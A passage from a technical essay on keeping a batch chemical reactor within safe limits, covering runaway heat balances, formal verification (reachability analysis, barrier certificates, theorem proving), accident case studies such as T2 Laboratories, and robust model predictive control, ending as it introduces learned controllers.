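7 d*T*/d*t* = 1,400 *ku* − 10*c*(*T* − 40),

where *c* is the opening of the coolant valve, from 0 to 1, and *k* is the rate at which the unreacted reagent reacts. The reagent balance is

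d*u*/d*t* = *f* − *ku*,

where *f* is the feed rate, 0.25 of the charge per hour. The term *ku* appears in both equations because the same reaction uses up reagent and releases heat.

The rate *k* rises steeply with temperature. The Arrhenius law describes this as *k* = *k*₀e^(−*E*/*R*Θ), where Θ is the absolute temperature, *E* is the energy that molecules need to react, and *k*₀ and *R* are constants. A simpler rule, that *k* is 1 per hour at 80 °C and doubles with every 10 K, is accurate enough here. At 80 °C, this rate leaves about a quarter of the charge unreacted during most of the feed.

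### Why cooling can fall behind

The chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff explained in the 1880s that a mixture ignites when its reaction releases heat as fast as the surroundings carry it away. In *Thermal Theory of Combustion and Explosion*, Semenov (1942) recalled putting this idea into mathematical form in 1927–28, after working on a similar problem, the breakdown of electrical insulators that heat up as they conduct.

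Semenov's argument compares two curves. Heat release grows exponentially with temperature, because the reaction rate does. Cooling grows only in a straight line, because it is proportional to the difference between batch and coolant. For the reactor with a quarter of the charge unreacted, the figures are:

| Batch temperature | Heat released | Most the jacket can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 70 °C | 175 kW | 300 kW |
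| 80 °C | 350 kW | 400 kW |
| 90 °C | 700 kW | 500 kW |
| 100 °C | 1,400 kW | 600 kW |

The curves cross at about 83 °C. Above that temperature the batch heats up even with the coolant fully open, until it has used up enough reagent to slow the reaction. If the cooling fails at 80 °C, the batch passes 83 °C in about three minutes and reaches the 90 °C trip in about nine. Restoring the coolant after five minutes would therefore not stop the rise immediately.

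A delay of this kind contributed to an explosion at a Monsanto plant that made nitroaniline. The University of Michigan's *Lecture 25* gives the figures. Managers had tripled production from the same reactor. When its cooling failed at 175 °C, the reaction was releasing about 270 kW, and the cooling system could have removed 375 kW. The cooling came back ten minutes later, but by then the batch had reached 195 °C and was releasing 460 kW, more than the 425 kW the system could remove. The batch exploded about an hour and a half later. A pressure relief disc that should have burst before the explosion had also failed.

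A heat-balance diagram can mislead because it treats the amount of reagent as fixed. *Oscillatory thermal instability and the Bhopal disaster* (2010) shows that, for the reaction of methyl isocyanate with water in surroundings at 19 °C, such a diagram predicts no runaway, whereas the full equations predict a catastrophic one. Ball (2012), in *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, makes the same criticism of runaway criteria for two explosives processes.

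The invented reactor has this problem too. With the coolant fully open, the batch would be in balance at 75 °C if the reagent reacted as fast as it arrived. In the two equations above, that balance is unstable, and a small disturbance would grow into wider and wider temperature swings. There is a different danger if the coolant is fully open from the start of the feed. According to the equations, the batch then cools to below 50 °C, and about 80 per cent of the charge is still unreacted when the feed ends. The temperature never approaches 180 °C, but a pump failure at that moment could take it past 200 °C.

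### How hot could the batch get?

The adiabatic temperature rise is how much a reaction would heat the batch if no heat escaped. It equals the heat released per kilogram divided by the batch's specific heat capacity. For the full charge in the invented reactor, it is 200 K. Assuming that no heat escapes is realistic for a large tank without cooling because the tank has little surface for its volume, according to an article in the Spanish magazine Industria Química.

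*Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop* (Salim and Sharratt, 2019) defines the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR) as the process temperature plus the unreacted fraction times the adiabatic rise. The reactor's safety specification limits this quantity, *T* + 200*u*, to 160 °C. The synthesis reaction is the intended one, and any decomposition that starts at the MTSR adds more heat.

The limit is sensitive to the heat of reaction. If a laboratory measured that heat 10 per cent too low, the true temperature rise is 220 K, and the permitted unreacted fraction at 80 °C falls from 40 per cent to about 36 per cent (80 ÷ 220). A controller that still allowed 40 per cent would appear to meet its specification, but the true MTSR would be 168 °C. If the cooling then failed and the feed continued until the 90 °C trip about five minutes later, the fresh reagent would raise the MTSR to about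 173 °C, only 7 K below the temperature at which decomposition starts.

The rate law can also be used to check whether the low-temperature trip at 70 °C is high enough. At 70 °C the reaction runs at half its normal speed. A batch that stayed just above the trip for the whole feed would end with 43 per cent unreacted and an MTSR of about 156 °C, which is acceptable. However, if the reaction were a fifth slower than assumed, the MTSR would be about 170 °C. Whether 70 °C is high enough therefore depends on how accurately *k* has been measured.

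### The batch as a hybrid automaton

The equations that describe a reactor change whenever a valve opens or a recipe step ends. A hybrid automaton represents this with a set of modes, each with its own equations, and rules for moving between them. In Kowalewski's survey *Hybrid Systems in Process Control*, from about 2001, an "activity" is the set of equations for a mode, an "invariant" is a condition that must hold while the system stays in the mode, and a "guard" is a condition for leaving it. A "reset" changes a variable when the mode switches, for example by setting a timer to zero.

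The reactor needs at least four modes:

| Mode | Feed | Jacket | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating | Closed | Warms the batch | Feeding at 80 °C |
| Feeding | Open | Holds 80 °C | Holding when the full charge is in; emergency above 90 °C or if the stirrer stops; heating below 70 °C |
| Holding | Closed | Holds 80 °C | Finished when the reagent has reacted; emergency above 90 °C |
| Emergency | Closed | Coolant fully open, if it works | None until an operator resets the trip |

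Writing the modes down shows sequences of modes that a recipe's author might not consider. For example, a batch that cools to 70 °C late in the feed returns to heating with up to 43 per cent of the charge unreacted. The jacket then adds heat to a batch whose MTSR is already 156 °C, and might push it over the 160 °C limit. Heating is safe at the start of a recipe, when the tank contains no reagent, but returning to heating late in the feed needs a further condition.

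### Computing every state the reactor can reach

A simulation follows one batch from one exact starting state, while reachability analysis computes every state that a batch could reach from a whole set of starting states. These states form the reachable set, and the safety property holds if none of them is unsafe.

Suppose the cooling fails during the feed, when *T* is somewhere between 79 and 81 °C and *u* is between 0.24 and 0.26. A simple method stores these ranges as a box and advances it by one minute at a time:

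1. **Guess a larger box** that should contain every state during the minute, such as 79 to 82.1 °C and 0.239 to 0.262.
2. **Find the fastest and slowest heating** anywhere in that box. Here they are about 61 and 45 K per hour.
3. **Check the guess.** The hottest possible batch gains just over 1 K and ends at about 82.0 °C, so the guessed box was large enough. If it had not been, the program would enlarge it and try again.
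4. **Calculate the new box.** After a minute, *T* is between about 79.7 and 82.0 °C.
5. **Compare the box with the guards.** Once part of it passes 90 °C, the program follows that part into the emergency mode and the rest in the feeding mode.
6. **Repeat** until the batch ends or the program finds no new states.

The temperature range grew from 2 K to about 2.3 K in one minute. Most of that growth is real, because a hotter batch heats faster. The rest comes from combining the worst values of every quantity, even when they can't occur together. This over-approximation may add impossible states to the box, but it never leaves out a possible one.

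Too much caution produces false alarms. Suppose the feed stops at 80 °C with 25 per cent of the reagent unreacted and no cooling. The batch heats up as the reagent reacts, and ends at 130 °C with none left. The smallest box around that path also includes 130 °C with 25 per cent unreacted, a state from which a batch could reach 180 °C. No batch can get into that state, but a program that merged the path into one box, perhaps because the timing of a mode switch was uncertain, would report a possible decomposition.

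A zonotope reduces this error. It consists of a centre point and several line segments along which the state may vary, so it can be tilted diagonally. A single segment from (80 °C, 0.25) to (130 °C, 0) describes the reactor's path exactly, because it represents the fact that a higher temperature goes with less reagent. Tools such as CORA and Flow* also use Taylor models, which approximate the solution of the equations with a polynomial and bound the error. Curved behaviour still adds error at every step, and cutting a set at a guard adds more. The usual remedies are shorter steps and smaller starting sets, which both take more computing.

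Kowalewski illustrates another difficulty with an automaton that has two modes and two variables, each changing at a constant rate. Every switch adds a new region half as long as the last, so the calculation never finishes. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide reachability for every automaton of this simple kind. An engineer can avoid the problem by checking only a limited period of operation, which is reasonable for a batch that ends after a few hours.

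The computation required by the exact method that Kowalewski describes also grows exponentially with the number of continuous variables. For a sense of scale, a grid with 100 divisions per variable needs 10,000 cells for two variables and 10 billion for five. Modern set representations avoid such grids, but a model with pressure, jacket temperature and several chemicals is still much harder to verify than one with *T* and *u*.

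### Proofs that do not follow the batch

A barrier certificate is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state, positive in the starting states and negative in the unsafe ones. If *B* can never decrease at the boundary *B* = 0, no batch can cross from the safe side to the unsafe side, so there is no need to calculate the reachable set. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses essentially this condition.

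The reactor's state limit provides a candidate:

*B* = 160 − *T* − 200*u*.

In the emergency mode the feed is closed. Putting the two balances into the rate of change of *B* gives

d*B*/d*t* = (10/7)*c*(*T* − 40).

This is never negative while the batch is at least as warm as the coolant, even if the cooling has failed and *c* is zero. A batch that enters the emergency mode with *B* positive therefore never exceeds 160 °C. The reaction rate has cancelled out, so the proof holds for any rate law. An engineer needs to know how much heat the reagent can release, but not how fast.

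The proof is harder in the feeding mode because fresh reagent lowers *B* by 50 K per hour. Full cooling offsets this only when the batch is above 75 °C, so the controller also needs a rule that closes the feed when *T* + 200*u* reaches 160. It also needs a reliable estimate of *u*, and the heating mode needs a limit on the heat the jacket adds.

Finding a certificate is often difficult, and failing to find one doesn't show that the reactor is dangerous. The function above also can't prove a tighter requirement, such as keeping the batch below 90 °C to protect the product. The rate law matters again here, because the peak temperature depends on how fast the reaction releases heat compared with how fast cooling removes it.

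Researchers have tried to make the search easier by training neural networks to act as certificates, but the networks still need checking. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out that a common type of network has sharp corners, where the usual derivative test doesn't apply. In an existing exact method, listing the ways the network's flat pieces meet at the boundary takes the most computation. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) learns a certificate from a finite number of sampled runs and gives a probabilistic guarantee for new runs. If the samples came only from normal reactor batches, that guarantee would offer little assurance about a cooling failure.

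The other option is deductive proof, in which a person and a program build a logical argument from the equations and a small trusted program checks each step. The argument can use symbols instead of specific numbers, so one proof can cover many reactors.

*Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (Bohrer, 2022) used a prover of this kind to verify models of chemical reactors. Bohrer believed they were the first reactor models in a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Two chemicals react in a perfectly insulated, well-mixed tank to form a third and release heat. The model tracks three concentrations, the temperature and a clock. At regular intervals, a controller predicts whether the batch could exceed its maximum temperature before the next check, and if so it switches the reaction off.

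KeYmaera X proved automatically that the temperature plus the heat still stored in the reagents stays constant, which is the same idea as *T* + 200*u*. Bohrer then proved that the controller keeps the temperature below its maximum in three increasingly realistic models. In the most realistic model, the reaction rate depends on the temperature and both concentrations. Bohrer had to guide the prover in places, including by supplying a polynomial worked out by hand.

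Two assumptions limit how far these results apply to a working reactor. KeYmaera X handles only polynomial equations, so Bohrer replaced the Arrhenius law with a rate proportional to temperature. Between 80 and 130 °C, a rate proportional to absolute temperature rises by 14 per cent, while the invented reactor's rate rises 32-fold. Bohrer also assumes that the controller can stop the reaction at will. He acknowledges that this suits processes that people can halt quickly, which excludes a tank full of unreacted reagent.

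### What earlier plant studies managed

The best-known attempt to apply these methods to chemical plants was a European project called Verification of Hybrid Systems (VHS), which ran around 2000. One of its test cases was an experimental batch plant that boils a solution in one tank and drains it into another. If the condenser loses its cooling, the pressure rises, so the controller has to turn off the heater. But if it does so too early, the solution cools and crystallises before the second tank is free.

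Kowalewski models the first tank with eight modes and one continuous variable, its temperature after the heater goes off. The temperature falls from 100 °C according to a linear equation, and crystals form between 35 and 30 °C. The safety question is whether the "solidified" mode is reachable. The problem involves two conflicting hazards, but it is much easier to analyze than a runaway because the solution in the tank releases no heat of its own.

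Other teams in the project simplified further. In *Verification and Optimization of a PLC Control Schedule*, Brinksma and Mader used SPIN, a standard model checker for discrete systems, to verify the plant's control program and find optimal schedules. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project planned from the start to try simulation as well, "due to the hardness of the problem".

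Kowalewski reported that industry wasn't using these methods, mainly because models took so much effort to build and the tools could handle so little. Computers and software have improved greatly since then, but Bohrer's 2022 comparison still listed restrictions on reachability tools, which typically check one specific reaction, for a limited time, with approximate equations. Neither Bohrer nor Kowalewski gives run times, so readers can't tell from their papers how long a proof for a full-sized reactor would take.

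### Would a proof have prevented the T2 explosion?

On 19 December 2007 a reactor exploded at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) gives the official account. T2 was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with the organic compound methylcyclopentadiene in the solvent diglyme. Operators heated the mixture to about 149 °C, let the reaction heat it further, and started the cooling water at about 182 °C.

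This time the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem, and ten minutes later the reactor burst. The investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The cooling jacket had a single water supply with no immediately available backup, so one stuck valve or blocked pipe could stop the flow.

When the investigators tested T2's recipe in sealed cells, they found two reactions. The intended one began at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C the sodium also reacted with the solvent, and the temperature rose by as much as 1,300 °C per minute. T2 normally operated only about 22 °C below the temperature at which this second reaction began.

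A model that assumed working cooling would not have predicted the accident, and one that included a cooling failure but only the wanted reaction would have predicted a milder runaway. The recipe in the Board's tests and the heat of reaction in the University of Michigan's slides allow a rough estimate. If the mixture absorbs about 2 joules per gram for each kelvin, the wanted reaction could heat it by about 100 K in total. For a cooling failure at 182 °C, the MTSR formula then gives 182 + 100*u*. If more than about 17 per cent of the sodium was still unreacted, the batch would pass 199 °C. T2 could not limit *u* by slowing a feed, because all the ingredients for this step were in the tank from the start.

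A model without the second reaction would show nothing unusual at 199 °C. A verifier would have compared the predicted temperature and pressure with whatever limits T2 had written, and might have accepted the design. Yet on the same figures, decomposing all the solvent would release four to five times as much heat as the intended reaction.

A model with both reactions reproduces the explosion. *Safety Module 1* (Willey, Cutlip and Fogler, 2021) provides one for students, who can switch off the cooling or vary the heat of the second reaction to find where the explosion no longer occurs. *Kinetic Modeling of the Reactions Involved in the T2 Explosion* describes how researchers estimated the model's rates from the Board's test data. The second reaction is so much faster than the first that solving the equations required special numerical techniques. A reachability tool would have the same difficulty,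 since a one-minute step is too long when the temperature can rise by more than 20 K in a second.

But those data came from tests after the accident. T2's chemist had run about 110 laboratory batches, none hotter than 193 °C, 6 °C below the temperature at which the second reaction appeared. A 1960 patent suggested that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's normal temperature, but the investigators found no published work on the hazards of this particular process and no sign that T2 had carried out the HAZOP that one of its consultants recommended. T2's model would therefore probably have omitted the second reaction, and a more powerful verifier would not have corrected the omission.

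A different specification could have helped, one requiring the batch to stay within the range T2's laboratory had tested, even after a cooling failure. Without cooling, a batch at 182 °C would stay below the upper limit of 193 °C only if no more than about 11 per cent of the sodium was still unreacted. A verifier would probably have rejected the process, even without information about the second reaction. T2 would then have had to add backup cooling, change the recipe or test at higher temperatures. Hotter tests in a sealed cell would have revealed the danger.

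The tested range has to include time as well as temperature. At Seveso in Italy in 1976, workers stopped a batch before the weekend and turned off the stirrer. The known decomposition of the mixture started at about 280 °C, but according to Salim and Sharratt, heat left in the jacket warmed the top layer to about 180 °C, where an unknown, slow reaction began. Seven hours later it became a rapid runaway that released a highly toxic dioxin. A short test at 180 °C could easily have missed the slow reaction.

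The assumption that the whole batch has one temperature also failed at Seveso. *Techniques de l'Ingénieur*, a French engineering reference work, notes that Semenov's theory suits a stirred reactor, but that solid or viscous contents can develop hot spots. The invented reactor enters its emergency mode when the stirrer stops, yet the proof for that mode still uses a single value of *T*. Before relying on that proof, the company would need to show that an unstirred batch can't develop a hot layer, or add a model of one.

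## How does model predictive control keep a plant inside its limits?

Model predictive control (MPC) keeps a plant inside its limits by planning ahead, applying only the first move of each plan and then planning again. It uses the model and the limits in every decision, whereas the proofs in the previous section check an existing controller. Refineries have run such controllers since the 1970s, which makes MPC the process industry's closest precedent for guaranteed-safe AI.

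### From oil refineries to chemical plants

A 1967 textbook on optimal control described this cycle of planning and replanning before industry used it. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, credit industry with making it work on operating plants. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version in 1973, and in 1976 Richalet and colleagues described a similar method, which they had used on a refinery distillation column, a power-plant steam generator and a PVC plant.

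Richalet's group also explained that steadier control earns little by itself, but pays by letting a company move its target closer to a limit. If a temperature varies by up to 4 K either side of its target, the target has to stay at least 4 K below the limit. Halving that variation lets the target rise by 2 K. The group reported benefits of $150,000 a year from the refinery column and energy savings of $220,000 a year from two columns at the PVC plant.

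The earliest versions of model predictive control handled limits in a rather improvised way. In 1983 Shell's engineers presented the calculation as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the limits appear explicitly. Later versions could rank the limits and drop the less important ones when no plan satisfied them all.

By 1999 vendors reported more than 4,600 applications of model predictive control, over twice as many as in a survey five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67 per cent of those the vendors classified by industry, and the largest controller had 603 outputs and 283 inputs. Each vendor decided what counted as one application, so these figures are rough. Adoption was slower outside refining. The survey's breakdown for linear controllers, reproduced in Rawlings's *MPC*, lists 1,985 applications in refining and 144 in chemicals.

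### The optimisation problem

At each step the controller measures the state of the plant, *x*₀, and looks for the moves *u*₀, *u*₁, … that

minimise ℓ(*x*₀, *u*₀) + … + ℓ(*x*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ₋₁) + *F*(*x*ₙ)

subject to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) and *g*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) ≤ 0 at every step *k*.

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) gives essentially this form for nonlinear MPC. In this section, *u* means the controller's move and no longer the unreacted fraction. The function *f* is the model, and *n* is the horizon, the number of steps the controller looks ahead. The term ℓ penalises whatever the company wants to avoid, such as missing a target or wasting energy. The penalty *F* on the final state stands in for everything after the horizon. The limits are in *g*.

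For the invented reactor, the state would be the batch temperature and the amount of unreacted reagent, and the moves would be the feed rate and the coolant valve's opening. The cost function might assign lower values to faster feeding. The limits would include the 90 °C temperature at which the trip acts and the valve's fully open position.

In refineries and petrochemical plants the model is usually linear, and engineers build it from experiments. They step each input up and down 8 to 15 times and record the response, with testing running around the clock for up to 15 days. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou report in *MPC* that testing and modelling often take more than half of a project's time, and that tuning cannot make up for a poor model. The finished controller typically runs every 30 seconds to 2 minutes.

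### Making sure that a plan always exists

A plan can respect every limit over the horizon and still lead to a state from which no acceptable plan exists. Suppose the reactor's controller predicts five minutes ahead and has only one temperature limit, 90 °C. The batch is at 80 °C, but half the charge is unreacted because the controller fed it quickly while the batch was cooler. With the feed closed and the coolant fully open, the reactor's equations predict about 84 °C in five minutes, so this plan meets the limit. But the batch will pass 90 °C about five minutes later, whatever the controller does.

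The controller needs recursive feasibility, which *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (Dennstädt, 2026) defines as a guarantee that if the optimisation problem has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next. The problem must also have a solution at start-up, which is called initial feasibility.

Control theorists usually obtain recursive feasibility with a terminal set, a collection of states from which a simple backup rule can keep the plant within its limits forever. The optimiser must choose plans that end in this set. At the next step, it can remove the move already made from the old plan and add one move of the backup rule at the end. The resulting plan may not be the best one, but it satisfies every limit.

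For a limit of 160 °C, the previous section's barrier certificate provides such a set, and the backup rule is to close the feed. A limit of 90 °C needs a smaller set, because the jacket then has to remove heat as fast as the reaction releases it.

All this assumes that the plant behaves exactly as the model predicts. After a disturbance, the plant is no longer in the state the old plan predicted, so following the rest of that plan may break a limit. Optimisation makes this more likely, because the most profitable plan often keeps the plant right at a limit. Raković (2016), in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, therefore advises engineers to design for robustness "rather than hoping to get it for free".

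### A tube around the plan

Tube MPC is one way to do so. Let *x* now be the difference between the batch temperature and 80 °C, in kelvin. From one step to the next,

next *x* = *x* + *u* + *w*,

where *u* is the controller's correction and *w* is a disturbance, such as a change in coolant temperature. Assume that the disturbance is at most 2 K in either direction and that the correction is at most 5 K. The deviation *x* must stay within 10 K, which corresponds to the trips at 70 and 90 °C. The model is much cruder than the reactor's heat balance, since it leaves out the unreacted reagent and lets the controller heat as strongly as it cools.

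A controller that ignored *w* might plan to hold the batch at exactly *x* = 10. A disturbance of 2 K would then take it to 12. Every new plan would start above the limit, so none would be acceptable.

Tube MPC instead makes its plan for an imaginary batch with no disturbances, and a feedback rule keeps the real batch close to it. Call the planned deviation *z* and the planned correction *v*, so that next *z* = *z* + *v*. The error is *e* = *x* − *z*, and the controller applies *u* = *v* − *e*. The next error is then

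(*x* + *v* − *e* + *w*) − (*z* + *v*) = *w*.

The feedback cancels the previous error completely, leaving only the newest disturbance. The real batch therefore stays within a band of 2 K around the plan, called the tube.

The limits on the plan follow by subtraction. The planned deviation must stay within 10 − 2 = 8 K, and the planned correction may use at most 5 − 2 = 3 K, because the feedback may need the other 2 K. The terminal set is every planned deviation within 8 K, since the imaginary batch stays where it is when *v* is zero. Three steps might look like this:

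| Step | Planned *z* | Error *e* | Actual *x* | Planned *v* | Applied *u* | Disturbance *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | −3 | −5 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the first step, the temperature and the correction are both exactly at their limits, so the margins are no larger than necessary.

Suppose the plan is at 8 K and a disturbance of 3.5 K arrives. The batch reaches 11.5 K, or 91.5 °C. If the plan also includes a correction of −3 K, the feedback adds −3.5 K, and the total of 6.5 K is more cooling than the reactor can provide. The guarantee no longer applies. In this simple model the batch could still recover, because 5 K of cooling would bring it back to 6.5 K plus the next disturbance. But it has already crossed the limit, and the trip has closed the feed.

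An engineer can design for disturbances of 3.5 K by keeping the plan within 6.5 K and its corrections within 1.5 K. Disturbances of 5 K would leave no room for the plan's own corrections. Above 5 K, no controller could guarantee the limit, because a run of bad disturbances would push the batch further at each step than the controller could pull it back.

The 2 K allowance also has to cover errors in the model. For example, the equation leaves out the way a hot batch heats itself. If this effect increased the deviation by 20 per cent at each step, a 10 K deviation would grow by 2 K and use up the whole allowance.

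Tubes needn't slow the controller down much. Rakovic and Mayne (2005) designed them for linear plants with bounded disturbances and found that the optimisation remained a quadratic program, only marginally more complex than in ordinary MPC. Justifying the bound on the disturbance beforehand is the difficult part.

### Scenarios and probabilities

A simple tube uses one fixed feedback rule, although the controller can revise its plan as new measurements arrive. Scenario-based MPC accounts for these revisions by planning over a tree of possible futures. For the reactor, the tree might branch at each step into disturbances of −2, 0 and 2 K, with separate later corrections on each branch. Ten steps would give 59,049 paths, so engineers usually let the tree branch only in the first few steps. Lucia (2025) teaches the method using a model of a polymerisation reactor with eight state variables and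 three controls. *Ellipsoidal partitions for improved multi-stage robust model predictive control* (2025) presents a variant that builds the controller from ellipsoidal sets.

The guarantee covers only the scenarios in the tree. In the linear example, checking disturbances of −2 and 2 K at every step is enough, because any disturbance between them leads to a temperature in between. In a real reactor, a moderate disturbance could be worse than either extreme, for example if it cooled the batch just enough for reagent to build up unnoticed.

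Engineers can also draw the scenarios at random. If a fixed plan keeps the plant within its limits in 300 independent random scenarios, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it would fail in fewer than one in 100. But if the optimiser chose the plan to suit those same 300 scenarios, the result is weaker evidence, and the engineers need more scenarios or a fresh set.

Chance-constrained MPC lets the plant break a limit with a small, stated probability. The textbook *Model Predictive Control Classical, Robust and Stochastic* applies tubes to such limits too. Suppose the reactor's disturbances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 K, and the batch must stay below 10 K with 99 per cent probability at each step. With the same feedback rule, the plan may go up to about 7.7 K.

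The 99 per cent probability applies to each step separately, so the probability of avoiding a violation over many steps is lower. If the plan stayed at 7.7 K for 50 steps, the probability of no violation would be only about 60 per cent (0.99⁵⁰). To reach 99 per cent over all 50 steps, the plan would have to stay below about 6.5 K.

That is stricter than the tube's 8 K because nearly 5 per cent of disturbances exceed 2 K under this distribution, whereas the tube is designed for disturbances of at most 2 K. The difference comes from the assumptions about rare disturbances, which are the hardest to measure. Neither design covers a pump failure unless the designer included one.

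### Soft limits in industrial controllers

Commercial MPC products mostly avoid the problem of missing plans by softening the limits. In Qin and Badgwell's survey, every product had hard limits on the controller's own moves, such as how far a valve could open. For plant outputs such as temperature, all but one used soft limits when planning the moves, and only three offered hard ones as an option. A soft limit has the form

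*y* ≤ *y*ₘₐₓ + *s*,

where the excess *s* can be zero or more, and the cost includes a penalty such as a constant times *s*². A large enough *s* satisfies any limit, so a limit on an output can't leave the optimiser without an answer. If the reactor were at 11.5 K, the controller would accept an excess of 1.5 K and plan to reduce it.

The drawback is that the controller can exceed the limit whenever the extra profit outweighs the penalty. Suppose each extra kelvin earns the company £1 per step, and the penalty is £5 times the square of the excess. The most profitable plan is then to run permanently 0.1 K over the limit, which earns 10p and costs 5p per step. A penalty of £5 per kelvin, without the square, would remove this incentive, because the same excess would cost 50p.

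Qin and Badgwell warn that hard output limits can also make the controller unstable in plants that at first respond in the wrong direction, and that a large disturbance can leave the controller with no plan that meets those limits.

The products in the survey also had limited defences against bad measurements. If a critical sensor failed completely, two of the leading controllers switched off immediately. But most products didn't detect a sensor that drifted within its normal range. If the reactor's thermometer read 5 K low, an MPC controller could hold the batch at 95 °C while its calculations showed 90 °C.

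When MPC switches off, the basic loops keep running, sometimes in a different fallback arrangement. The interlocks work whether or not MPC is running. Soft limits are tolerable because protection is separate from control. The temperature can slightly exceed a soft limit of 88 °C because a separate PLC program closes the feed at 90 °C.

### Robust MPC outside the journals

Of the vendors in the 2003 survey, only Honeywell offered a product that automatically accounted for model error in its tuning. Engineers entered estimates of the error, and the software chose settings for the worst case. Users of the other products checked robustness by simulation. Honeywell reported 696 applications of its linear controllers, so worst-case design probably reached many real plants. This method improved the tuning but didn't prove that temperatures or pressures would stay within limits.

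IFAC (2019), the international federation of control engineers, asked members of its industry committee which methods had made a high impact in industry. Of those who responded, 62 per cent said MPC had and 26 per cent said robust control had. Among respondents from the process industries, only about 10 per cent said so of robust control. The survey measured the impressions of a committee of about 80 people, but the gap is large.

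Most of the recent evidence for robust MPC comes from simulation. *A Robust Model Predictive Control Method for Networked Control Systems* (2025) applies tube MPC to a model of a stirred-tank reactor whose feed concentration varies unpredictably by up to 0.5 moles per litre. The controller kept the reactor in its target set. The paper's other test is an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, describe stirred tanks and inverted pendulums as the field's favourite test beds, and argue that real applications also require deep knowledge of the particular industry.

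*Tube-based robust nonlinear model predictive control of anaerobic co-digestion* (2026) simulates a digester that runs on farm waste. The tube controller handled noisy measurements and wrong reaction rates better than ordinary MPC did, but a tube calculated in advance could be too cautious. The researchers plan to test the controller on a small pilot plant.

*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) tests MPC closer to production, though its controller learns from data instead of using a tube. The researchers ran it in "advisor mode" on 16 production batches from a process that must deliver material at a set moisture and temperature. They scored it with a process capability index, which divides the distance from the average to the nearer quality limit by three standard deviations. Industry typically considers a score above 1.33 good. For moisture, the plant's existing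 control had a median well below 1, and the simulated MPC did substantially better. But nobody applied the controller's moves to the plant, so the size of the improvement depends on the model that predicted it.

*Steady-State Analysis of Industrial MPC Controllers* (2025) examines a controller with 47 variables at the Slovnaft refinery in Slovakia, where operators loosen or tighten some of its limits to suit conditions. A proof for such a controller would have to hold for every limit an operator can enter.

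Theorists are also reducing the assumptions a guarantee requires. Ordinary tube MPC repeatedly applies a model that predicts one step ahead. *Robust Multi-step Model Predictive Control with Guaranteed Stability* (2026) extends the method to models that predict several steps ahead directly. *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) builds tubes around models learned from data. Learned models need this protection because, according to the review *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), they can predict badly in situations missing from their training data.

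Dennstädt's controller uses no terminal sets. It combines MPC with a simple feedback rule that needs no model and reacts more strongly as the error nears its permitted bound. He proves that, for a broad class of systems, the error stays within the bound even if the model has the wrong structure. Such feedback can require very large corrections, so he also derives limits on the control effort. For the reactor, the guarantee would be useful only if that effort stayed within the 400 kW that the jacket can remove at 80 °C.

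### How MPC won trust without proofs

Few plant engineers saw a need for these theorems. Qin and Badgwell found that practitioners did not consider stability a serious problem and wanted to know which variables to control, when a model was good enough that testing could stop, and why a controller was performing badly.

Companies gained confidence in stages. Engineers tested the controller in simulation, then connected it to the plant and compared its predictions with the plant's actual behavior before closing the loop and letting it adjust the process. Financial returns also came quickly, with payback times of months, and sometimes weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*. Hawkins and Hackney (2012), in *Advanced Process Control*, recall that companies often went ahead without a formal economic analysis because they generally accepted the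 benefits.

This trust depends on the operators. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, describes operators who switch MPC off whenever they don't understand its actions, even correct ones. For example, MPC may let one moisture reading fall below target to bring another closer to its own, which can look like a mistake to someone used to separate control loops. Performance also declines as equipment and raw materials change, and a third of MPC users in a Japanese survey called dealing with this a major problem. Forbes and colleagues conclude that many industries need better algorithms less than they need software that is easier to use and maintain.

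A proof would not remove the operators' objection. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, an engineer discussing Dow's experience said operators must turn off anything they can't explain. Dow had tried an AI assistant that answers questions about a running MPC controller, but the results were mixed because Dow's specialists felt the answers added little insight.

MPC's record shows that an automatic controller can become valuable and trusted without a formal proof of safety, but the conditions were favourable. Most applications were in refineries and similar plants, where a linear model is usually adequate, operators could take over, and separate interlocks guarded the dangerous limits. Batch reactors are harder to control this way. Brandner and Lucia report that most batch plants still run on hand-tuned recipes and simple control loops, because good models are often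 unavailable or too complex to optimise in real time.

A learned controller for the hypothetical reactor would have the same modelling problem and be harder for operators to understand. It would also tempt the company to run with less cooling in reserve. A safety proof would be more useful there than it was in refineries. MPC always keeps a safe backup plan, and the same method can serve as a safety filter around a learned controller.

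## How can a learned controller be kept within proven limits?

Engineers can keep a learned controller within proven limits by checking each of its commands before it reaches the valves, and by having a simpler, verified controller ready to take over. The proof then has to cover only the check and the backup, so the learned controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

### Why plants try reinforcement learning

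In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase its total reward. This rule, called a policy, is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands. For the invented reactor, the reward might rise with the feed rate and fall as the temperature moves away from 80 °C.

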